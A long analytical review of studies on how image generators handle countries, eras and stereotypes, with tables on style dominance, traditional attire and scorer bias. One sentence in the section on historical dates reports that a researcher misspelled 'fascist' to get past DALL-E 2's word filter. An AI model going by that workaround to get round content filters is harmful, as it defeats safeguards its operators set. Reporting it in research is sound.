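Users who dislike the first result often ask for a correction. Seo and colleagues tested such corrections with image editors, models that change an existing picture according to a written instruction. They used an editor from each of the five model families and started with pictures from the same family. They applied the instruction "Change the image to represent {era} {subcategory} in {Country}" five times, feeding each result back into the editor.

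Seventeen people, each with close knowledge of one of the countries, rated the results. India had two raters and the other countries had three each. They saw the original picture beside the first, third and fifth edits in random order. They scored image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

By the fifth edit, four of the five editors had lost between 48% and 70% of their starting rating in China, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The same four lost less in India (19% to 31%) and Kenya (6% to 46%). The paper's text gives India's average decline as 49.5%, but the figures in its table average about 20%. Small groups of raters may also differ in how strict they are, so the ranking of countries isn't very informative.

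Across the 30 combinations of editor and country, CLIP scores changed by about 5% at most and rose by less than 1% on average. Qwen-Image's editor had the largest increase, 5.1%, on images of Nigeria, but the human rating for those images fell by 66% to 1.14, the lowest final rating in the study.

Some of that collapse was probably due to lower image quality. The human rating combines quality with culture, so a blurred but culturally accurate image would also lose points. An automatic score for visual appeal fell too, from between 4.0 and 4.4 to about 3.0, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the CLIP score. Seo and colleagues argue that these general scores miss cultural errors, which is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the combined human rating how much of the decline was cultural.

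They also built a scorer that retrieves background from Wikipedia, writes yes-or-no questions about the culture and has a VLM judge answer them. The scorer agreed with the raters on the best image 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7%. Agreement was much less even across editors. With Stable Diffusion, it stayed below 45% in every country for the worst image at the fifth edit.

Stable Diffusion was also the only editor whose human ratings stayed fairly stable, changing by between −10.4% and +2.3%. Seo and colleagues recommend it for images that must stay culturally faithful through several edits. However, it also altered the pictures least, according to a measure of visual difference, so it may have kept its ratings without carrying out the instructions.

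The researchers asked Qwen-Image's editor for a traditional wedding in each of the six countries, five times over. According to the *Exposing Blindspots* project page, Western gowns replaced local dress and the weddings drifted towards one look. This contradicts both the era and the country in the instruction. It is the reverse of the pyramids problem, because a generic wedding replaced the local one. The example covers only one subject and one editor, and the ratings for the wider test combine the eras, so they don't show how often this happens.

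### Colours, flags and accessories

Another test started with a green mannequin on a white background. The editors had to add the country's capital behind it, a sign in the local language, a typical food, modern clothing from the country and finally traditional accessories. Image quality fell as the editors added more. The signs often turned into gibberish, and the images with accessories had the lowest quality ratings.

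The fourth instruction (for Kenya, "Put on modern Kenyan clothing") is one of the study's most direct requests for something modern. Qwen-Image's editor followed the food and clothing instructions better than FLUX.1's did, but the paper again doesn't report how often the clothes were modern in each country.

Seo and colleagues also asked image-editing models to transform a whole scene, such as one set in China, into another country's style. They inspected the results from two models but did not score them. Both models preserved the layout and the pose, but they often left clothes, buildings and signs unchanged or made them worse. Qwen-Image's editor tended to change the colours or add national symbols. In earlier trials, adding an era or other context to the instruction had made little difference.

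When the target was a country other than the United States, the result often looked like a drawing or painting, while American versions stayed photographic. This is the study's clearest link between place and style. Unlike the original prompts, this instruction didn't ask for photorealism, so the drawings and paintings didn't replace a requested style. "Transform this image into the Chinese style" can reasonably mean a style of painting. But "the American style" is just as ambiguous, so the difference in results still suggests a learned association between country and style.

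The researchers also count it as a failure that people often kept their original skin tone when the target country was in Africa or Asia. That criticism is harder to accept, since the test was supposed to preserve the subject's identity.

### Architectural styles and periods

A knowledge gap is a serious possibility for any request that combines an era with specialised imagery. *Architecture inside the mirage* (Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems (Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney) on 20 architectural styles and 10 details, such as types of column. In January 2025, each system made four images per prompt, for a total of 600 across the five systems. Two architectural historians judged whether each image was accurate.

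On average, 42% of the images were accurate. The best system, Imagen 3, reached 52% and the worst, Microsoft's system, 32%. Prompts that the researchers classed as common averaged 2.05 accurate images out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare ones. All four images were wrong in 42% of sets, and all four were right in 31%.

The results for rare prompts fit a knowledge gap, but other errors look more like a familiar image replacing the requested one. The systems drew Corinthian capitals, the leafy tops of classical columns, correctly 95% of the time. They drew the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals correctly only 5% of the time, and about 60% of their attempts at these resembled Corinthian ones. Some requests for Gothic Revival, a movement of the 18th and 19th centuries, produced buildings closer to late medieval Gothic.

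Magrill and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a standard image when they have seen too few examples of the requested one. If so, a knowledge gap and a learned association can both contribute to the same error. The systems succeeded 5% of the time, which is little evidence that they could draw a Doric capital at all, so these failures don't meet the definition of an override. A clearer test would describe the shape, a round cushion under a plain square slab, without using the word "Doric".

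The styles were mostly European and American, and no prompt combined a style with a country. Egyptian Revival, a Western style that borrows from ancient Egypt, did comparatively well for a rare prompt. Egypt's famous monuments would spoil a picture of an office in Cairo, but they are close to what a user asks for with this style.

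## Historical dates that change the picture's style

A date such as 1935 is exact, unlike "modern", but it can change a picture's style as well as the clothes and furniture in it. Most photographs from the 1930s are black and white, and the only pictures from the 17th century are paintings, drawings and prints. A model trained on these pictures may associate each period with the look of the pictures made then.

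*On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)* (Offert, 2023) describes a test from October 2022, in which Offert asked DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, for "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935", misspelling "fascist" because the system blocked the word. The picture was in colour, but it had the bright reds and subdued, sepia-like tones of early Kodachrome slides. In trials with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Offert found it difficult or impossible to get a colour photograph of such a parade that did not look like early Kodachrome or a colourised black-and-white print. Only many extra keywords or negative prompts, which describe what the picture should avoid, changed the look.

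The picture had the colour the prompt asked for, so this isn't an override. The prompt didn't mention a type of film, and a real colour photograph from 1935 would look much the same. The essay includes no counts, and the trials concerned one politically charged subject, so they don't show how often a date determines the style of an ordinary scene.

### Ten periods and three models

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) measured this with HistVis, a dataset of 30,000 generated images. Every prompt followed the pattern "A person [activity] in the [time period]". The 100 activities, such as cooking dinner, praying or listening to music, were possible in any period. The ten periods were the 17th to 21st centuries and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 schnell each made ten images per prompt, so each model made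 1,000 images for every period.

To sort the images by style, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,400 pictures from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. An existing model, DINOv2, converted each picture into an embedding, which the classifier used to label the picture as a drawing, engraving, illustration, painting or photograph. The classifier correctly labelled about 90% of another 1,600 WikiArt pictures, doing best on paintings and photographs and worst on drawings.

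A separate rule relabelled any photograph with very little colour as "monochrome". The term covers only photographs, so a black-and-white engraving counts as an engraving. Offert's Kodachrome-like parade would probably count as an ordinary colour photograph, so this experiment can't detect that subtler effect.

The researchers then calculated a Visual Style Dominance score for each model and period, which is simply the largest share of images in any one style:

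dominance = number of images in the most common style / total number of images

For the 17th century, for example, the classifier labelled 947 of SDXL's 1,000 images as engravings. The score is the share of images in the most common style, so here it is 947/1,000, or about 0.95. The paper's main table gives 0.93 and doesn't explain the difference. An even mixture of the six possible styles would score 0.17.

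The table shows the most common style and its share. An asterisk marks results where the researchers could not statistically separate the most common style from the second most common. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they changed SDXL's prompts.

| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting 88% | painting 86% | engraving 93% | engraving 83% |
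| 18th century | painting 84% | painting 79% | engraving 89% | engraving 80% |
| 19th century | painting 58% | painting 64% | engraving 61% | engraving 51% |
| 20th century | photograph 83% | photograph 66% | illustration 35%* | illustration 82% |
| 21st century | photograph 84% | photograph 94% | illustration 83% | illustration 90% |
| 1910s | monochrome 75% | monochrome 82% | monochrome 73% | painting 78% |
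| 1930s | monochrome 77% | monochrome 79% | monochrome 73% | painting 51% |
| 1950s | monochrome 50%* | monochrome 54% | monochrome 66% | illustration 82% |
| 1970s | photograph 91% | photograph 85% | photograph 33%* | illustration 70% |
| 1990s | photograph 95% | photograph 96% | illustration 50% | illustration 56% |

The original prompts didn't specify a style, so the first three columns show defaults. Many are reasonable. Someone who asks for a scene from the 1930s may well expect a black-and-white photograph, and a high score can reflect a sensible choice, as with colour photographs for the 1990s. But the style also depends on the model. SDXL mostly made engravings for the 17th century, while its successor, Stable Diffusion 3, mostly made paintings.

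The wording of the date also matters. "The 20th century" usually produced colour photographs in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, but "the 1930s" usually produced monochrome ones. For prompts naming the 1970s, both models usually produced colour again. On this evidence, the year in "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo in 1975" is unlikely to cause a black-and-white picture, but 1935 might.

### Asking for photorealism

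The second experiment comes closer to an explicit request. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić made another 1,000 images for each period, beginning SDXL's prompts with "A photorealistic image of" and adding the negative prompt "black and white image". Image programs usually apply a negative prompt by replacing the unconditional prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted description, so that each step moves the picture away from that description.

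Monochrome images became less common, but colour photographs mostly didn't replace them. The most common style changed from monochrome (73%) to painting (51%) for the 1930s, and from monochrome (66%) to illustration (82%) for the 1950s. For the 17th century, SDXL still produced engravings 83% of the time. The researchers conclude that changing the prompt is not enough to overcome the model's deep-rooted historical associations.

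That explanation is convincing for the earlier centuries. Engravings are usually black and white, so both changes to the prompt should have discouraged them. SDXL could also produce photographs of people, which made up about a third of its original images of the 1970s. An engraving produced from a request for photorealism is therefore probably an override, although the study did not show that SDXL could produce a photorealistic 17th-century scene with any other wording.

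Historical associations are a weaker explanation for the 1930s and 1950s. In SDXL's original images of the 1930s, paintings were less common than illustrations, which ranked second at 16%. Prompts asking for photorealism also increased the share of illustrations for the 21st century from 83% to 90%, although that period has no old-fashioned style to overcome. For the 1970s, colour photographs were narrowly the most common style in the original images, but illustrations made up 70% after the researchers asked for photorealism.

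The wording of the new prompts may be the cause. People often use "photorealistic" to describe paintings and computer graphics that resemble photographs, and seldom use it for photographs, so SDXL may have learned to associate the word with artwork. The negative prompt could have had a similar effect, because "black and white image" describes many photographs, and steering the model away from it might also steer it away from photography. The researchers made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated, and they did not try the more natural request for "a colour photograph".

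For the decades, the negative prompt or the new wording removed much of the monochrome, so the negative prompt was not simply too weak there. It may have been too weak for the engravings. The paper doesn't report how the results changed with the guidance scale, which could help to answer this.

The classifier may also have mislabeled some images. To test how much this mattered, the researchers resampled the images 5,000 times and randomly changed some labels based on the classifier's error rates on WikiArt. The share of monochrome images among SDXL's original 1930s images fell only from 73% to 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 73%. Random mistakes can't explain the 1950s result either. Even if a fifth of the 820 images labeled "illustrations" were really something else, 656 would remain.

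A systematic mistake is harder to rule out. The classifier learned from human-made pictures on WikiArt, and it might label a smooth, brightly coloured SDXL image as an illustration when a person would call it a photograph. The random changes would not reveal this mistake if it were consistent. The paper doesn't report whether people checked the style labels on generated images, so some of the shift from monochrome to illustration could really be a shift to colour photographs that look artificial. This mistake is less likely with the engravings, because few photographs look like engravings.

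The researchers tested the changed prompts only on SDXL. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 produced colour photographs more readily for recent periods, so they might have followed the changed prompts better.

### Smartphones in the 1950s

A picture can have a suitable style for its period and still contain an anachronism, something that did not exist at the time. HistVis includes headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić searched for such errors in two stages:

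1. The language model GPT-4o read each prompt and suggested anachronisms that might appear, with a yes-or-no question for each. For music in the 18th century, one question was whether the person was using headphones or a smartphone. GPT-4o made about nine suggestions per prompt.
2. Three VLM judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) answered the questions for every image, and the majority answer counted.

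The researchers calculated two measures for each type of object. Frequency is the share of all images from a model and period in which the judges found the object. Severity is the same share, but calculated only over the images for which GPT-4o had suggested the object. Despite its name, severity doesn't measure how serious an error is. If the judges find modern telephones in 10 of 1,000 images, the frequency is 1%. If GPT-4o had suggested telephones for only those 10 images, the severity is 1.0.

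Modern clothing was the most frequent anachronism but had low severity, presumably because GPT-4o suggested it for so many prompts. Audio devices and ironing equipment were rarer overall but much more likely to appear in images of related activities. In Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 17th century, modern ironing equipment had a severity of 1.0, compared with 0.03 for clothing.

This pattern suggests that the activity in a prompt can influence the image more than the date does. "Listening to music" leads generators to add headphones, much as "Egypt" leads them to add pyramids. Some of the supposedly timeless activities, such as "communicating using a device" and "navigating using a device", also make the mistake more likely, because a device in present-day captions is usually electronic.

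When a modern object appears in only some of the ten images for a prompt, the model can evidently draw the scene without it, so it seems to be overriding the requested date. When the object appears in all ten, the model may instead lack knowledge of the period. For example, it may never have learned what people used to iron clothes in the 17th century.

Stable Diffusion 3 made the most errors. The judges found at least one anachronism in about 15% of its images of the 17th and 18th centuries, over 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images. The rate was 12% to 13% for FLUX.1's images of the four earlier centuries and below 5% for SDXL's.

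SDXL, the model most prone to producing engravings, therefore seemed the most historically accurate. The engraving style may have led it to include clothes and tools that suited the period, in which case removing that style could introduce more modern objects. Objects may also be harder for the judges to recognise in an engraving. Anachronism rates for the photorealistic prompts would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report them.

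They compared the judges with people, using 1,800 images from Stable Diffusion 3. The combined vote agreed with the human answers 75% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone, 68% for Llama and 63% for Qwen. But the judges flagged only 10% to 25% of Stable Diffusion 3's images, depending on the period. If people flagged a similar share, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them at least 75% of the time, which is no worse than the combined vote.

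There are also fewer human answers than the design suggests. Three people rated each image, giving 5,400 responses, but removing unreliable participants left only 2,040, an average of 1.1 per image. Either many images dropped out of the comparison or many "majority" answers came from one person. *Synthetic History* is good evidence that these models make conspicuous anachronisms, but the exact rates are uncertain. This is particularly so because *AnachroBench* (2026) found that vision-language models are much worse at relating objects to a period when a picture contains an anachronism.

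### Dates without countries, and newer tests

None of the HistVis prompts names a country, so the results don't show whether "Egypt in the 1930s" produces more monochrome images than "the 1930s", or whether the place makes anachronisms more likely. The models may often have set the scenes in Europe or North America. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the faces in the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who would have taken part in each activity worldwide. White people generally appeared more often than estimated, though less so for the 21st century. This is weak evidence, because a language model's estimates are a poor substitute for historical records.

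The experiment also used open models that newer systems have since overtaken. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested dates more recently, but it also used five older open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, SDXL, its faster variant SDXL-Turbo, and FLUX.1-dev. The prompts asked for "a photorealistic image" of landscapes, animals, buildings, maps or artworks at a particular time or age. The researchers left people out of the prompts to avoid mixing errors about time with demographic stereotypes.

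Two annotators judged 500 images, about 20 per model in each category. They recorded separately whether the requested subject was present and whether the image reflected the requested time. The models usually drew the right subject, except in the artwork category, where subject and period are hard to separate. But no model got the time right in more than 75% of images in any category. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, had the best average for time at 46%. FLUX.1 came second at 38%, even though its images had far fewer visible defects.

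The building prompts come closest to combining place, date and style. One asked for a photorealistic image of the Berlin Wall in Germany on 23 October 1983. The researchers chose 71 structures that no longer exist and gave each two dates before its demolition and two after. If a model draws the structure intact for a later date, it may have followed the name and ignored the date, or it may not know when the demolition happened. Prompts with the later dates are also slightly contradictory, since they ask for a picture of something that was no longer there.

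The scores published by Holtermann and colleagues don't show how often a date changed the requested photorealistic style. One annotator counted images that weren't photorealistic as defective, while the other counted only visible distortions, and the researchers adopted the second, more lenient standard.

There is better evidence on how current systems handle style alone. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, on 1,000 prompts. A judge model trained on ratings by art-school graduates scored each feature 0 (fail), 60 (pass) or 100 (excellent). Camera and lens style averaged above 66 across the systems, one of the highest results. Current systems may therefore be much better than SDXL at producing a requested kind of photograph, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they still do so when the date suggests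 a different style, as in a colour photograph of the 1930s.

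## Traditional dress in everyday activities

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) paired everyday activities with countries, whereas HistVis paired activities with periods. DALL-E 3 and a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also called Nano Banana Pro), each made one image of each of 206 nationalities doing each of five activities, for a total of 2,060 images. A typical prompt was "A candid photograph of a group of people from [country] jogging".

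Alsudais labelled an image "traditional" if at least one person, even a spectator in a soccer image, appeared to wear traditional clothing, including clothing typical of the wider region. A second label, "impractical", marked jogging and soccer images in which a participant wore something unsuitable for sport. This included business suits, so the label doesn't measure traditional dress alone. The paper doesn't mention a second person checking the labels.

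Overall, 28.4% of the images showed traditional attire, and 15.9% of the sports images showed impractical clothing. The last column of the table comes from a test of rewritten prompts, discussed below.

| Activity | Traditional attire | Impractical clothing | Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" (DALL-E 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple cooking at home | 44.7% | – | 88.5% |
| Group at a coffee shop | 42.5% | – | 31.5% |
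| Group playing soccer in a park | 23.3% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Group jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| Person working on a laptop at home | 12.1% | – | 1.0% |

The use of traditional attire varied widely by region, appearing in 70.4% of images for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In Gemini's images of couples cooking, 19 of the 21 for the Middle East and North Africa showed it. By income group, traditional attire appeared in 53.3% of images for low-income countries and 41.6% for lower-middle-income ones. Income was less strongly associated with dress than region was (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for income and 0.43 for region). Alsudais tested the two separately, so the income pattern may partly reflect where the poorer countries are.

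DALL-E 3 produced traditional attire more often than Gemini (31.1% against 25.7%). Gemini, the newer model, showed no clear improvement on impractical sports clothing. It produced such clothing more often than DALL-E 3 (18.2% against 13.6%), though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Each combination has only one image, so the result for any single country is unreliable. Alsudais repeated the soccer prompt for one country, making five images with each model, and nine of the ten received both labels. But that country's original images had also received both labels, so the repeat shows only that such a result can be stable.

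### When the nationality and the activity conflict

None of these prompts mentioned clothes, so the clothing is the model's default. The activity still limits what makes sense, since people can wear almost anything to a coffee shop but few would go jogging in long robes. The country's name makes clothes that the model associates with that country more likely, while "jogging" favours shorts and running shoes.

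A picture of joggers in robes still shows people jogging, so it isn't an override. It matches the explicit request but not the implied one, that the joggers wear clothes suited to running. A lack of knowledge about sportswear is unlikely to be the cause, since 84% of the sports images showed practical clothes.

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked for people wearing caps. The images of Americans showed baseball caps, but those of Indigenous Americans showed feathered headgear. The prompt specified caps and the model could draw them, so this is an override. The paper doesn't report how many of the images had feathers.

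### Pictures that barely change with the activity

Ghosh and colleagues use "exoticism" to mean exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. Their main experiment tested whether those features persist when the prompt includes an activity, as in "Person from Libya getting groceries". They generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, and some with DALL-E 3 for comparison. For each country, they used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar these images were to images generated without the activity ("Person from Libya"). A score near 1 means that adding the activity hardly changed the image.

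The average was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Among those 13, Colombia had the lowest score, at 0.63, and Papua New Guinea the highest, at 0.88. The images showed people from Papua New Guinea shirtless and in face paint both while cooking and on a flight, and Mexicans playing soccer in sombreros. Egypt scored 0.73, and some Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while cooking or travelling by plane.

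The score covers the whole picture, so similar backgrounds or poses would raise it even if the clothes changed. The researchers checked for misleadingly low scores, such as when two outfits differed only in colour, but misleadingly high ones matter more for their argument. The paper also gives the number of images per prompt as 25 in the main text but two in an appendix. The gap between the two groups of countries is still large, and the examples suggest that clothing accounts for at least some of it.

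### Cultural symbols and modernity

Prompts that name no activity leave more of the image to the model. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) used phrases such as "women in China", combining 11 subjects with 12 countries. GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana each generated one image per prompt, 396 in all. Four vision-language model judges counted cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing and religious buildings, and rated how modern each image looked.

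Images of the seven countries that the paper calls Eastern (among them Egypt, Brazil and Russia) averaged 4.02 cultural symbols, compared with 2.87 for the five Western ones. Egypt had the highest average, at 4.67, and the United States the lowest, at 1.92. The groups overlapped, with France (3.73) and Germany (3.55) both averaging more than South Korea (3.43).

The results for modernity are less reliable. The paper's text gives averages of 2.67 for Eastern countries and 4.12 for Western ones on a scale from 1 to 5, a very large difference. Its table gives 0.42 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between those country averages isn't statistically significant. The Eastern averages match when converted to the same scale, but 0.53 corresponds to about 3.1 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the Western average in the text may be a point too high.

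Zhao and Liu also report that the difference in cultural symbols appeared mainly in pictures of women (3.90 against 2.43) and was small in pictures of men (2.52 against 2.37). Pictures of cities barely differed on an index combining political and cultural symbols. The prompts did not ask for modern clothes or any activity, so all of these results describe what the generators produce by default.

### Scorers that prefer traditional dress

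When a system keeps only the highest-scoring of several images, a scorer that favours traditional dress would make such clothing more common in the results. Alsudais tested three scorers on 9,270 image-prompt pairs: CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, a language model that rated how well each image fitted its caption.

With the original prompts, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher average scores to images with traditional attire than to images without it. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the averages were 33.51 against 32.83 for CLIP, 26.63 against 24.66 for ALIGN, and 79.96 against 74.44 for GPT-4.1 mini.

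Alsudais then scored the same images against shorter captions. One kept the country ("A group of people from [country] jogging") and another removed it ("A group of people jogging"). The table gives the effect size, the difference in scores between the two groups of images divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means that images with traditional attire scored higher.

| Scorer | Original prompt | Short caption with country | Same caption without country |
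|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ALIGN | 0.61 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.14 |

The last two columns are the best comparison because only the country's name changes. Removing the name halved CLIP's preference and reversed the preferences of the other two scorers. The pattern was similar for impractical sports clothing: images with it scored higher under the original prompts, but without the country's name they scored clearly lower with ALIGN (−0.52) and GPT-4.1 mini (−0.53). These two models evidently score robes as a poor match for jogging unless the caption names a country.

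However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clothing. Images with traditional dress came disproportionately from certain regions and may also have had more distinctive furniture or scenery. Comparing the scores of two pictures of joggers from the same country that differ only in clothing would isolate that effect.

### The word "traditional" in rewritten prompts

OpenAI's system rewrites prompts before DALL-E 3 receives them, and its API returns the rewritten version. For a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt added traditional Saudi attire, a traditional Saudi dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that produced images with traditional attire, compared with 16.6% of those that produced images without it.

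Part of that gap comes from the mix of activities. The word appeared in 88.5% of cooking prompts, where it could describe the food, and cooking images also showed traditional clothes most often. Even if the word had no connection with clothing within any single activity, it would appear in about 39% of the prompts behind images of traditional clothes and 22% of the other prompts. These figures assume that DALL-E 3's images of traditional clothes were spread across activities in the same way as the two models' combined. By this rough estimate, the mix of activities accounts for about half of the gap.

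The sports images are informative because the word was rare in their prompts. It appeared in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts behind images with impractical clothing, compared with 4.7% of the others. The association is strong, but more than three-quarters of the images with impractical clothing came from prompts without the word. Other wording could have had the same effect. One rewritten prompt asked for players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting image was given both labels.

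These figures show a correlation, and a controlled test of prompt revision, covered in a later section, is better evidence of cause.

### What people actually wear

Many people do wear traditional clothes every day, such as shalwar kameez in Pakistan and long white robes in the Gulf, so a coffee shop full of people in jeans could also misrepresent a place. Alsudais gives no figures for how many people wear traditional clothes in real life, so the study can't show whether 70.4% is too high for the Middle East and North Africa.

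The way Alsudais labelled groups makes it harder to judge whether the share of "traditional" images is realistic. If one in five people in a city wears traditional clothes, a random group of five will include at least one such person 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so a high share could be realistic. But Alsudais notes that in the cooking and coffee images, everyone in the picture tended to wear traditional attire. At the same one-in-five rate, all five people would wear it in only 0.03% of random groups. Friends often dress alike, so the true figure would be higher, but the calculation shows why researchers should count people as well as images.

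The best evidence would be a representative sample of photographs or videos of the same activities in the same countries, labelled by the same rules and broken down by age, sex and city or countryside. GeoDE can't provide this because it avoids people. Alsudais suggests ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities. Some images can be judged without a survey. For example, modern Egyptians do not wear a pharaoh's headcloth on a plane.

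Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, come closest to measuring such a baseline. They tested six models on 576 social activities, such as greetings, meals and weddings, in 16 countries. A language model listed stereotyped features for each country, and a scorer measured how strongly each feature matched the generated images and real photographs of the activity. An image's exaggeration score is the largest amount by which any feature's score exceeds that feature's average in the real photographs. For example, if "mosque" averages 0.20 in the photographs and scores 0.30 in a generated image, and no other feature exceeds its average by more, the exaggeration score is 0.10.

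All six models exaggerated traditional dress more for the 11 countries of the Global South than for the United States and four European countries. The differences were small, ranging from 0.10 for the Global South and 0.06 for the other countries in Qwen-Image to 0.07 and 0.06 in GPT-Image-1. The method may understate the exaggeration, because the real photographs used for comparison came from Google searches and the researchers kept the five with the highest CLIP scores for each activity. If CLIP gives higher scores to photographs of traditional dress when a caption names a country, the ones kept probably show more of it than daily life does.

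Another reply is that users who name a country want to see some sign of it. That is reasonable for a travel poster, but less so for a picture of office workers jogging at lunchtime. In the same study, raters from the countries shown tended to find exaggerated images less faithful, although people from elsewhere might prefer them. Users who want traditional clothes can ask for them, so it matters more whether users who want ordinary clothes can get them by asking. Alsudais never added "in running clothes" to the prompts.

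### Cultural vectors as a remedy

A model's developers could also change how strongly it expresses a country's culture. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first trained a copy of the model further on pictures of activities in one country. They then subtracted the original model's internal numbers, called weights, from the new ones. The result is the country's cultural vector, and they added a fraction of it back to the original:

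adjusted weights = original weights + *α* × cultural vector

If further training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, the vector's entry for that weight is 0.10. With *α* = 0.7, the adjusted weight is 0.57. Changing *α* requires no additional training, so a developer can strengthen or weaken the effect for each image.

The researchers trained the main version on about 100 images per country, generated by DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. The score for exaggerated or stereotyped elements fell from 2.28 in the original model to 2.00 at *α* = 0.7, while full further training raised it to 2.39. The rating for how well the image depicted the activity in that country rose from 3.44 to 4.56. The exaggeration score was lower still at *α* = 0.5, at 1.84, but at *α* = 2 it reached 4.61 and the images became incoherent.

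Those tests used activities that also appeared in the training images. On ten new activities per country, the method did not reduce stereotyping. The exaggeration score rose slightly, from 2.35 to 2.44, although the depiction rating still improved, from 3.42 to 3.70. The new activities are a better guide to how the method would handle an arbitrary request.

Using GPT-4o as the judge adds some doubt. GPT-4.1 mini, from the same company, rated traditional attire more highly in Alsudais's test, and GPT-4o may have similar preferences. The training images came partly from DALL-E 3, which often produced such attire. Vectors trained on real photographs had a slightly lower exaggeration score (1.94), but people from the countries shown preferred the version trained on generated images in 62.1% of comparisons.

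Malakouti and colleagues also combined the vectors of culturally similar countries to try to improve images of countries that had no vector of their own. People from 11 countries ranked the resulting images against those from the original model and from a simpler way of combining vectors. The new method had an average rank of 1.72, where 1 is best, compared with 2.08 for the original model. However, applying Iran's vector lowered the overall faithfulness score for images of the United States from 3.92 to 2.48, so a system would have to choose the right vector for each request.

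## Requests that agree with a stereotype and requests that contradict it

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for images that contradicted its stereotypes. The prompt "a poor person" had produced faces with dark skin, so they tried "a white poor person". Most of the new faces still had darker skin, but with a few features such as blue eyes. A prompt for a photo of an African man "and his fancy house" produced a simple or broken-down building, and asking for a mansion didn't help. Calling the man wealthy put him in a suit but didn't change the house.

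Bianchi and colleagues found similar failures in OpenAI's DALL-E. In the image for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled woman was listening to someone else. With "blonde" in place of "disabled", the woman led the meeting. DALL-E could evidently draw a woman leading a meeting, so the first result looks like an override, but this is a single comparison. They chose striking examples and give no success rates for these prompts. They also note that a Google image search finds photographs of African men in front of mansions. Such pictures therefore exist, but Stable Diffusion may not have learned from them.

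In a small trial with Midjourney 5.1, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev tried to reverse the familiar picture of a white doctor saving African children. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white* (2023), Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately. When Alenichev asked for both together, the children were almost always Black, and the doctors were white in about 22 of more than 350 images. The Ethox Centre at Oxford describes one image that reversed the request, showing a white doctor helping Black children.

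Each half of the request worked separately, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the cause. But image models of that period also often attached a description to the wrong person when no stereotype was involved. For example, in 25 of 152 images of a traditional African healer helping white children, white men wore beads and boldly printed clothes. If prompts for white doctors treating Black children had succeeded far more often, the stereotype would be a more likely cause than this general error. Michigan Public reports no such comparison, and Alenichev said the trial wasn't designed as a rigorous study.

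### Stereotypical pull

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem across 135 nationalities and similar groups. They define "stereotypical pull" as a model's tendency to produce stereotyped images even when the prompt is neutral or asks for something else. They took the stereotypes from SeeGULL, a collection that links groups with attributes, and kept only attributes that a picture can show.

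For each group, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 15 images per prompt. Default prompts, such as "an Egyptian person", named only the group. Other prompts added an attribute that SeeGULL links with the group, or one that it doesn't. The researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each pair of image sets.

| Group | Default and stereotyped | Default and non-stereotyped | Stereotyped and non-stereotyped |
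|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.910 |
| United States | 0.880 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| Japanese | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.855 |

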